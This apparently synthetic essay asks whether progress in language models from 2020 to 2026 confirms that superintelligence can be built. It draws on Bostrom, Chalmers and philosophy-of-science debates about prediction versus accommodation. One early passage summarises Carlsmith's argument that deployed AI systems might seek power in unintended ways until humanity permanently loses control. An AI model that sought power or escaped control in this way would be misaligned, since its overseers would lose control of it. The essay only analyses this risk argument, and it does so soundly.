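# Did Language Models Confirm That Superintelligence Can Be Built, or Was the Claim Fitted to Them?

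## The claim that superintelligence can be built

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect far smarter than any human. Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity generally start from the premise that people can build one. For decades, people defended that premise with general arguments about brains, evolution and computers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since provided a more concrete case to examine. They have gained abilities quickly since 2020 as companies trained them on a larger scale. Some people see this as a prediction come true. Others answer that the premise didn't specify how general AI would arrive, so success by any other method would have fit it equally well.

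The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills and general wisdom count among those fields, as does creativity in science. A chess program does not qualify because it does only one thing. Bostrom argued that a company or the scientific community does not qualify either. Both can do things that no individual can, but neither is an intellect, and a single person outperforms both at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

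The definition specifies a level of performance but not how to achieve it. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he took no position on whether it would be conscious. A language model or a simulated brain would qualify if it performed well enough. This openness has kept the term usable through several changes in technology, but it also adds to the suspicion that the claim can be fitted to any new system.

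### Its place in the risk argument

The feasibility premise is that people can build a superintelligence with means they could foreseeably have. Two careful writers have stated close but not identical versions of it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument for existential risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build a certain kind of powerful AI system; (2) people will have strong reasons to build one; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to make than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage; (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability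 of about 65 percent and all six together about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent a year later. The argument requires the first premise, but most of Carlsmith's doubt was about the other five. Because the probabilities multiply, certainty about the first would raise the original 5 percent only to just under 8, if the others stayed the same.

Carlsmith's "certain powerful kind" of system is also weaker than a superintelligence. It has to beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It also has to make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. A machine that did all this but was hopeless at everything else would fit Carlsmith's description but not Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Refuting the feasibility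 premise would therefore not refute Carlsmith's argument.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued in steps that machines will far surpass human intelligence. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

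Chalmers supported the first step by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second step depends on how people get to AI. If they use what he called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve, then improving it gives AI+. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not a smarter one. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

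The argument for the step to AI++ comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines will design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers saw that this depends on a proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence must bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the series never ends, these gains compound to only about 21 percent, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

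### Five claims that travel together

"Superintelligence is coming" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The possibility claim is that the laws of physics permit a superintelligence. The feasibility premise is that people can build one. A route claim is about the technical path, such as hand-coded knowledge, brain emulation or large-scale learning. A date claim is about when superintelligence will arrive. The speed claim is that it will follow soon after human-level AI.

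The possibility claim has the least against it. Carlsmith argues for it from the brain's physical limits. The brain has about a hundred billion neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computer chips switch around ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a computer can be as big as a warehouse. It would be odd if human intelligence were the physical maximum.

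One can accept all that and still deny that anybody will build a superintelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this position, though it discusses human-level machines. The paper grants that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program reproducing it exists in principle. But it offers a proof that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the work required grows astronomically as the situations the program must handle get more complex.

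In their proof, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can sample flawless data on how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. To succeed, Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of producing a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than guessing would. The proof then uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, one is given a source of data, promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and asked to find out which. Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, one could solve the problem by feeding its data to that method and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Therefore Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

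*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes this. The contradiction arises only for a method that can cope with any data Perfect-vs-Chance might supply. Human behaviour is one source of data, probably with a good deal of structure, and a method could learn from it while failing on more perverse sources. The theorem also concerns imitation, whereas a superintelligence has to outdo people, which it might do without behaving much like them. The proof therefore does not show that the feasibility premise is false, but the position it defends, that something can be possible in principle and still out of reach in practice, is coherent.

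Richard Sutton thinks superintelligence can be built, but not through language models. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said "We will reach superintelligence". He also argued that language models start in the wrong place because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world if they act. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, also considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company. Sutton would have no reason to give up on superintelligence if language models stalled, and if they did reach it, he would be wrong only about the method.

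A writer can favour a route to superintelligence without committing to a date. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom favoured machines that learn roughly as brains do and outlined a case for superintelligence within the first third of this century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

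A date for human-level AI doesn't settle how soon superintelligence would follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how likely AI would be to become vastly better than humans once human-level machines exist. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents an older survey that put a similar question to several groups. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90 percent in the group with a special interest in artificial general intelligence and 50 percent in TOP100, a more technical group. A researcher with the technical group's view could be sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and still give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2065.

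The reverse combination has defenders too. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so one could not be confident of seeing it within a few decades. Yet they thought the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence rapidly. Part of their reasoning connects these two views. If the missing ingredient is a software insight, a longer wait makes for a faster rise, because hardware keeps improving while people look for the insight and the program can run in many fast copies as soon as it exists. Chalmers held a milder version. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010, but thought the steps beyond it would take decades at most.

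### Language models from 2020 to 2026

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. The parameters determine how the network turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the computer compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

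Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the sum comes to

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

Developers can raise the figure by making the network larger, giving it more text, or both. That is what people usually mean by training at larger scale.

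In further training by reinforcement, the model writes a whole answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The check might be whether a computer program passes its tests or whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right. In the interview, Patel put to Sutton the usual account of how the two stages fit together: predicting text gives the model a sensible first idea of how to approach a problem, so it is right some of the time, and reinforcement then has something to reward. Sutton did not accept this as a foundation for learning about the physical world, where a system has to act to discover how things work. He did allow that in mathematics a model can have a real goal, which is to find the proof. The disagreement affects how to score the route claims, because the more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement,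 the harder it is to say whether its success is evidence for text prediction or for the kind of learning Sutton has been recommending all along.

GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs and pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its input, but its text easily drifted off topic. Carlsmith, writing the year after it appeared, mentioned it only in passing, as the sort of system whose outputs do not reveal whether it plans. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model further trained on human ratings of its answers, and it drew wide public attention. GPT-4 followed in 2023 and was much better at examinations and programming. From late 2024 developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models learned to work through many intermediate steps before answering. By the summer of 2025 such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International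 Mathematical Olympiad. The leading public models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, work as agents that use software on their own, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Language models changed a great deal in the six years from GPT-3 to the models of late 2026, but that progress does not necessarily support all five claims. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. It concluded that futures of this sort can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. This is too sweeping, because a prediction with a date can fail. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and none had been built by then. A claim that gives no date and no route is much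 harder to disprove. We therefore need to ask which of the five claims the progress since GPT-3 tested, and whether any of them could have failed.

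## Prediction and accommodation

People can adjust almost any theory to fit facts they already know, so it matters whether a claim could have failed. Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation. A theory predicts evidence if it implied the evidence or made it likely, and nobody had built the theory to fit that evidence. It accommodates the evidence if somebody built or adjusted the theory to fit it. Predictivism is the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

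The debate grew out of theories about things nobody can see. In 1749 David Hartley proposed that a subtle fluid fills the brain and nerves and carries vibrations, and he used it to explain sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and sexual desire. As Barnes describes in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, critics pointed out that Descartes's physics, Galen's physiology and Ptolemy's astronomy could also be adjusted to fit the known facts. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition of the French Academy with an essay arguing that light is a wave, when most physicists thought it was a stream of particles. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its centre. That seemed absurd, but Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

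William Whewell and John Herschel concluded that predicting phenomena nobody had seen can justify belief in a theory about unobservable things. Whewell reasoned that a theory could not get a surprising result right by chance. He also thought the wave theory of light had explained new kinds of phenomena as they turned up, whereas the particle theory, in his words, "required new machinery for every new set of facts".

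The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's reply that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921 and explained why prediction seems special. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before the data come in usually already has a reason for it, and that reason and the data together make a strong case. A hypothesis made up to fit the data is supported only by the data. Keynes thought that if the early proposer was merely guessing, proposing the hypothesis before the data came in adds no support.

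Colin Howson later put this in terms of probability. Suppose two frameworks look equally credible. The first implies a particular result. The second has a free parameter, which its core leaves open and people use data to fill in. If this parameter has ten equally likely values and only one yields the result, then the result is certain on the first framework and has a probability of one in ten on the second. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on a rival, is therefore 10, so observing the result makes the first framework ten times as probable as the second. This calculation doesn't depend on who knew what when. So Mill and Keynes could agree that the experiment supported the wave theory more than the particle theory and still deny that its date mattered.

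### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper cared less about whether a theory's predictions succeed than about whether it makes any. He thought that followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event after it happened. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, so the astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have found the theory wrong. Popper called a prediction risky if, without the theory, we would have expected an event incompatible with it.

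To corroborate a claim is to support it with a test it could have failed. Popper used the word more narrowly. He accepted David Hume's argument that past evidence never justifies conclusions about what we have not observed, so he denied that passing a test makes a theory even probably true. He still said we should "tentatively accept" theories that survive. Critics such as Wesley Salmon have asked why we should, if survival is no evidence that a theory is true, and Popper never had a good answer. One can agree with Popper that a theory must risk failing a test to be corroborated without accepting his view of induction.

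Imre Lakatos tried to make Popper's account fit what scientists do, which is often to keep a theory that has just failed a test. He described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when predictions fail. In the Newtonian programme, the laws of motion and gravity belonged to the hard core and the number of planets to the belt. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and astronomers then found Neptune.

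A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only ever revise it to fit unfavourable results. Supporters can therefore protect a hard core for a long time, provided that their revisions keep leading to discoveries. But this standard depends heavily on what "novel" means, and Lakatos's followers soon disagreed about that.

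### What counts as new evidence

The usual test case is the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and Newton's theory gives a slightly wrong rate for this movement. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades when Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915. Whether Mercury's orbit counts as novel evidence for Einstein's theory depends on how "novel" is defined.

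On the temporal definition, evidence is novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Popper and Lakatos used this definition, but hardly anybody defends it now, partly because Mercury's orbit doesn't count as novel under it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, sees no reason why old evidence should always count for less when the order of discovery may be a historical accident.

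Elie Zahar suggested in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. By that standard, if Einstein wanted his theory to explain Mercury's orbit, the orbit is not novel, however he arrived at his equations.

Evidence is use-novel if nobody used it in constructing the theory, whenever it became known. Zahar conflated this with his own definition, and Michael Gardner later separated the two. Einstein could have hoped all along to explain Mercury's orbit, and the orbit would still be use-novel if its details did not shape the theory. Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, treats the orbit as a standard example, but the history is disputed. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, cite Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other. They also point out that use-novelty is harder to check than the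 date the evidence became known, because one has to know what went into the theory.

Alan Musgrave proposed that evidence is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not imply it, a definition we can apply without knowing how Einstein reasoned. Mercury's orbit clearly counts as novel evidence for Einstein's theory, because Newton's theory gave the wrong figure. Worrall objected that the precession of the equinoxes, an effect of the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, follows just as naturally from Newton's theory as from Einstein's. If Musgrave were right, this effect would have stopped supporting Newton's theory as soon as Einstein published, although nothing about the theory or the Earth had changed. It makes more sense to say that the effect supports both theories but doesn't favor either. Musgrave's definition is useful for deciding which theory is better supported, but not for deciding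 whether a theory has any support.

Most recent work relies on use-novelty. But if it matters in itself whether a theorist used the data, then scientists have to look into the theorist's biography to assess the theory. Barnes calls this the paradox of predictivism, because prediction seems obviously better in examples such as the bright spot, yet biography seems obviously irrelevant. Many philosophers have responded by adopting weak predictivism, the view that prediction is only a sign of some other good quality, though they disagree about what that quality is.

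### Maher's coin and Lange's variant

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, suggests that the quality is a reliable method. In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, then reports those results and predicts heads on the 100th. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have asserted the same 100 results, and the evidence is the same. Yet the people Maher consulted put the probability of heads on the last toss at about a half in the first case and close to one in the second.

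It is easy to see why if we put in some numbers. Suppose one predictor in a million has a perfectly reliable method and the rest guess. A reliable predictor is certain to get 99 tosses right, while a guesser has a chance of (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct calls, the odds of reliability against luck are

10⁻⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²³.

The odds that the person who predicted the results had a reliable method began at about one in a million. After the correct predictions, a reliable method is about 6 × 10²³ times likelier than luck. The person who read back the results would have got them right with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at about one in a million.

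The result depends on the length of the run. With only 20 correct calls, the same calculation gives 10⁻⁶ × 2²⁰, or almost exactly even odds. The number of forecasters matters too. Barnes imagined a community of coin-flip forecasters and, as Douglas and Magnus report, concluded that the successful one starts to look like a lottery winner if the community is large enough. A million people guessing would produce, on average, about one perfect record over 20 tosses.

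Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight, saw gaps in the pattern and described three elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical of his predictions and thought little of the method. When John Newlands had presented a similar scheme in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. After gallium and then scandium were discovered and matched Mendeleev's descriptions, chemists became much more confident in his third prediction. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the first 62, so Maher argues that chemists must have become more confident because they had seen the method work.

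Howson and Allan Franklin denied that Mendeleev's case works like the coin example. The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Mendeleev's table also organised many facts that chemists already knew, and it is hard to tell whether this or his predictions impressed them more. Maher himself shows that the advantage of prediction depends on certain assumptions. For example, if the tosses had already taken place and the experimenter asked for predictions only when the 100th toss was tails, a guesser's 99 correct calls followed by "heads" for the 100th would be a sign that "heads" is wrong.

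Marc Lange changed the example so that the advantage disappears. In his version, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people expect the pattern to continue. We now trust the person who watched about as much as the person who predicted. Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list of results seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, a set of statements so unrelated that confirming one gives no reason to believe another. An example is "The Sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." When somebody predicts a random-looking list correctly, we suspect that something connects the results after all, whereas in an alternating list we can already see the connection.

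On Lange's account, there is nothing wrong with accommodation itself, but it tends to produce patchworks. His example is Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that objects contract as they move through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz added this suggestion to his electrodynamics to explain why experiments had failed to detect the motion, and evidence for one did not support the other. Dellsén notes, though, that if we can already see that a theory is a patchwork, learning that it predicted something should not change our minds. Prediction is informative on Lange's account only while we are unsure how a theory's parts are connected.

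### Other reasons to prefer predictions

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. A theorist may pick a theory that fits the data because they designed it to fit, or because their way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. If we can rule out design, the fit is evidence of good aim. Otherwise we learn nothing about the theorist's aim, just as we learn nothing about an archer's aim from a target painted around the arrow. That isn't a reason to distrust the theorist. The archer may still be a good shot, and a theory designed to fit the data may still be true.

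Peter Lipton worries that accommodation invites fudging. In the eighteenth century, many chemists held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, a few chemists answered that phlogiston must have negative weight. Anyone can see what is wrong with negative weight by examining the theory directly, but Lipton argues that we should still consider how a theory came about, because theorists are poor judges of their own repairs. A change that seems natural to its inventor may seem forced to everyone else, and if it was made to answer an embarrassing result, that is some evidence that it was forced.

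Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offer a more exact version of this worry. Data contain errors, and a curve that passes through every point has fitted the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. Under certain conditions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data with the formula

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

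where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −50 and a wiggly curve with ten has −45, their scores are −52 and −55. The line should predict better even though it fits worse.

Hitchcock and Sober say that once we have the scores, it no longer matters who predicted and who accommodated. When we cannot inspect the theory or don't know how the theorist arrived at it, prediction is a useful sign that the theorist has not overfitted. Douglas and Magnus think this situation is normal outside curve-fitting. For instance, there is no agreed way to count the free parameters of Newtonian mechanics, so nobody can work out its score.

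Deborah Mayo argues that prediction is valuable because it can test a hypothesis severely. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. By this standard, some accommodation is perfectly good. A teacher who averages a class's test scores and announces a result of 1,121 has built the claim from the data, but could hardly have arrived at it if it were false. By contrast, Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If 200 such pairs were unrelated, about ten would still look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. A researcher who picks out those ten afterwards has not severely tested any of those links.

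Worrall replies that calculating an average does not test it, because the calculation could not have contradicted the claim it produced. Douglas and Magnus add that we can judge how severe a test was only if we know how it could have misled us. We often know this in a controlled experiment but usually not in a new or messy field.

Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to tamper with the data, whereas one who fits a hypothesis to existing data has no need to. Douglas and Magnus conclude that prediction serves several purposes at once and that no single one explains its value. That seems right, and it implies that the value of prediction varies from case to case. Knowing that somebody predicted a result is most useful when we know little else about the theory.

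### Worrall on free parameters

Worrall asks which part of a theory the evidence supports, rather than who knew what. He starts with an uncontroversial case of using data to build a theory. The core of the wave theory of light is that light consists of waves in some medium. It doesn't specify the wavelength of any particular light, such as the yellow light of a sodium lamp. That wavelength is a free parameter, and the sensible way to set it is from a measurement.

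When light passes through two narrow slits onto a screen, it makes a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. Let d be the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wave theory then implies that the wavelength is

λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

Suppose the slits are 0.1 millimetres apart, the screen is a metre away and the next bright fringe is 5.89 millimetres from the centre. The wavelength is then 589 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. We now have a specific theory, that light is a wave and that sodium light has a wavelength of 589 nanometres, and it fits the fringes perfectly.

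If light is a wave, this must be its wavelength, so the measurement is conclusive for somebody who already accepts the wave theory. But it gives a doubter no reason to accept the theory, which would have fitted just as well if the fringe had been at 4 or 7 millimetres. The physicist would have written down a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The data support the specific theory only if its core already has independent support, and they don't add any to the core.

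He then shows that a notorious dodge by the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse has exactly the same structure. Gosse reconciled fossils with a recent creation by proposing that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. If you are certain that God created the world in 4004 BC much as it is now, the fossils show you which version of that belief to hold, but they give you no reason to hold the belief itself. Physicists treat the sodium measurement as good science and Gosse's proposal as a joke because the wave theory had other evidence in its favour and the theory of a recent creation did not, even though both used the data in the same way.

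A core can gain support from independent evidence. Once we have the wavelength from the two-slit fringes, the wave theory implies what sodium light should do in a different experiment, with a single slit. If that slit is 0.2 millimetres wide and the screen is again a metre away, the first dark band should appear about 2.9 millimetres from the centre. We can't adjust the wavelength to suit this result without spoiling the fit to the two-slit fringes. If the band is there, it supports both the specific theory and the idea that light is a wave. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory in the same way. Newtonians used the motion of Uranus to work out where another planet should be. Proposing that planet gave doubters no reason to believe Newton's laws, but finding it did.

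The other way is for the evidence to follow from the theory's core with almost no added assumptions. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes stops, moves backwards for a while and then carries on. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, matched this by having Mars travel on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moved around the Earth. He needed the observations to choose the epicycle's size and speed. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, as Copernicus held, the Earth regularly overtakes Mars, and Mars then appears to go backwards. Astronomers had known about this motion for centuries, but Worrall still counts it as a prediction of Copernicus's theory, because nobody had to adjust the theory to produce it.

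We can score a theory by counting the results it implies that were not used to construct it. A wave theorist has to use either the two-slit or the one-slit result to find the wavelength, but can then predict the other, and so scores one point. A particle theorist who invents new forces to match each result scores zero, and a theory that implied both results without using either would score two.

Worrall also answers the objection about biography. Musgrave had asked what happens if two scientists reach the same theory and only one of them used the data. Suppose somebody guesses 589 nanometres without using the data. The guess is impressive, but the core of the wave theory still gives no reason for that value over any other, so the two-slit fringes don't support the core. For Worrall, support depends on whether the theory needed the data, which anybody can check by looking at the theory.

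On Worrall's account, accommodated evidence gives a theory conditional support, which becomes ordinary support once other evidence supports the theory's core. Douglas and Magnus are therefore unfair to call the account too stark on the grounds that it gives accommodated evidence no weight. Their stronger objection is that applying the account requires knowing which claims belong to the core and which parameters the core leaves open, which is often unclear outside mathematical physics.

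It is similarly hard to judge when evidence follows "naturally" from a theory's core because, as Worrall concedes, no core implies anything entirely by itself. One could keep Copernicus's core and add an epicycle for Mars that exactly cancels its apparent backward motion. Worrall rightly calls this assumption monstrous, but people who like a theory tend to find its helping assumptions natural.

Even a false theory can have independent support. Ptolemy's epicycle brings Mars closest to the Earth while Mars is moving backwards against the stars, so Mars should look brightest then, and it does. The theory put the wrong body at the centre but correctly predicted something it had not been designed to fit. Worrall therefore concludes only that a theory with such successes is probably "along the right lines".

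### Ad hoc changes and old evidence

People who suspect accommodation often call a change to a theory ad hoc, which usually means that it rescues a claim from a difficulty without adding anything new that can be tested. Zahar distinguished three senses. A change is ad hoc₁ if it has no new testable consequences, ad hoc₂ if it has some but none has yet come true, and ad hoc₃ if it goes against the spirit of the research programme. Gosse's explanation of fossils is ad hoc₁. The proposal of a planet beyond Uranus was ad hoc₂ until astronomers found Neptune, but it was never ad hoc₁, because they could use it to work out where to look. The proposal that phlogiston has negative weight comes closest to ad hoc₃, since it clashed with what chemists otherwise believed about matter.

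The distinction is useful because only ad hoc₁ is a serious objection when someone first makes a change. A change that is ad hoc₂ may just not have been tested yet. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to reconcile an anomaly with the accepted physics. Critics regarded the particle as ad hoc, but physicists detected it in the 1950s. Whether a change is ad hoc₃ depends on how scientists interpret the spirit of a programme, and their interpretations change.

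Old evidence causes a separate difficulty for anybody who measures support with probabilities. Evidence e supports a hypothesis h if learning e raises the probability of h. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

In 1915 astronomers were already sure of Mercury's orbit, so P(e) was 1. If Einstein's theory implied the orbit, P(e | h) was also 1, and Bayes' theorem gives P(h | e) = P(h). Nobody accepts the resulting conclusion that the orbit did not support relativity.

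Howson's solution is to use the probabilities we would have had if we had not known e. Then P(e) is below 1, and e can support the theory again. Worrall doubts that this is coherent, because it is unclear what else a physicist would have believed in 1915 without knowing about Mercury. In practice, we can often just compare how probable each theory makes the evidence. Setting aside what we know about the orbit, Einstein's theory made the observed figure very probable and Newton's made it very improbable, so the likelihood ratio strongly favours Einstein's. This works less well when a hypothesis is too vague to give the evidence a definite probability, because the ratio then can't be calculated.

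### Tests for a claimed prediction

These accounts disagree about why prediction matters, but they suggest similar questions to ask when somebody says that a theory predicted something.

1. **What result would have counted against the theory?** Poisson could name one for Fresnel's theory, a shadow with no bright spot. If nobody can name such a result, the evidence did not test the theory.
2. **Did the theory need the evidence?** It doesn't matter much whether the evidence was already known. If people used it to fill a gap in the theory, the core has to get its support from somewhere else.
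3. **What did the best rival imply?** Evidence that two theories imply equally well gives no reason to prefer either of them.
4. **How many other predictions were there, and how did they turn out?** Some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong. Bode's law, a numerical rule for the distances of the planets, was right about Uranus and the asteroid belt and then badly wrong about Neptune.
5. **Which part of the theory did the work?** Fresnel thought that light waves travel through an elastic medium. Physicists later abandoned the medium and kept much of his mathematics, so the bright spot was never good evidence for everything he believed about light.

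## What early proponents forecast about the route

Whether language models confirmed a prediction depends on what people had predicted beforehand. Several writers who expected superintelligence also described how they thought people would reach it, in texts going back to the 1960s. None of them forecast that a network trained to predict text would become the leading candidate. Some correctly predicted important parts of this route, while others rejected parts that later worked.

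### Neural networks that learn language

The earliest forecast is in some ways the closest. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought the first one would probably use "a very large artificial neural net", though he did not offer a design.

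Good expected computers to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But the cortex has billions of neurons working at the same time, each with thousands of connections, so a computer that did one thing at a time would probably still fall short. Partly for this reason, he thought the machine had to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. Neural networks now run on chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel, without radio links.

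Good expected the machine to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Each artificial synapse would have one of a fixed set of strengths. Its strength would have a small chance of going up a step when it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of going down if it stayed idle for long enough. This is much cruder than language model training, which calculates whether raising or lowering each connection's strength would reduce the error.

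He also wanted the machine to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He suspected that natural language, rather than formal logic, might be essential to scientific imagination. He thought the builders would not have to solve the problems of meaning first, because a neural net could pick up semantics from experience.

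Nothing in Good's scheme corresponds to predicting text. He did write that a central difficulty in modelling memory was estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred, and a language model has to do something similar when it processes a sentence nobody has written before. But he saw this as part of the problem of recall and did not propose it as a way to train a machine.

Good got the date wrong, but his forecast about the kind of machine has done much better, since the most capable systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that handle language well and learn partly by reinforcement. He would have been wrong about the route if programs made of hand-written rules had become the most capable systems instead. He allowed for that possibility, writing that his theory of the brain would still be useful to psychology if the first ultraintelligent machine did not contain a neural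 network. Strictly, his forecast is still open, because nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine.

### How much computing power a mind needs

By the 1990s, proponents could put numbers on the hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take

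10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue had the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that power. The two figures agree if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. This agreement adds little support for the estimate, because the efficiency is a free parameter. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an efficiency of one third would have seemed plausible too.

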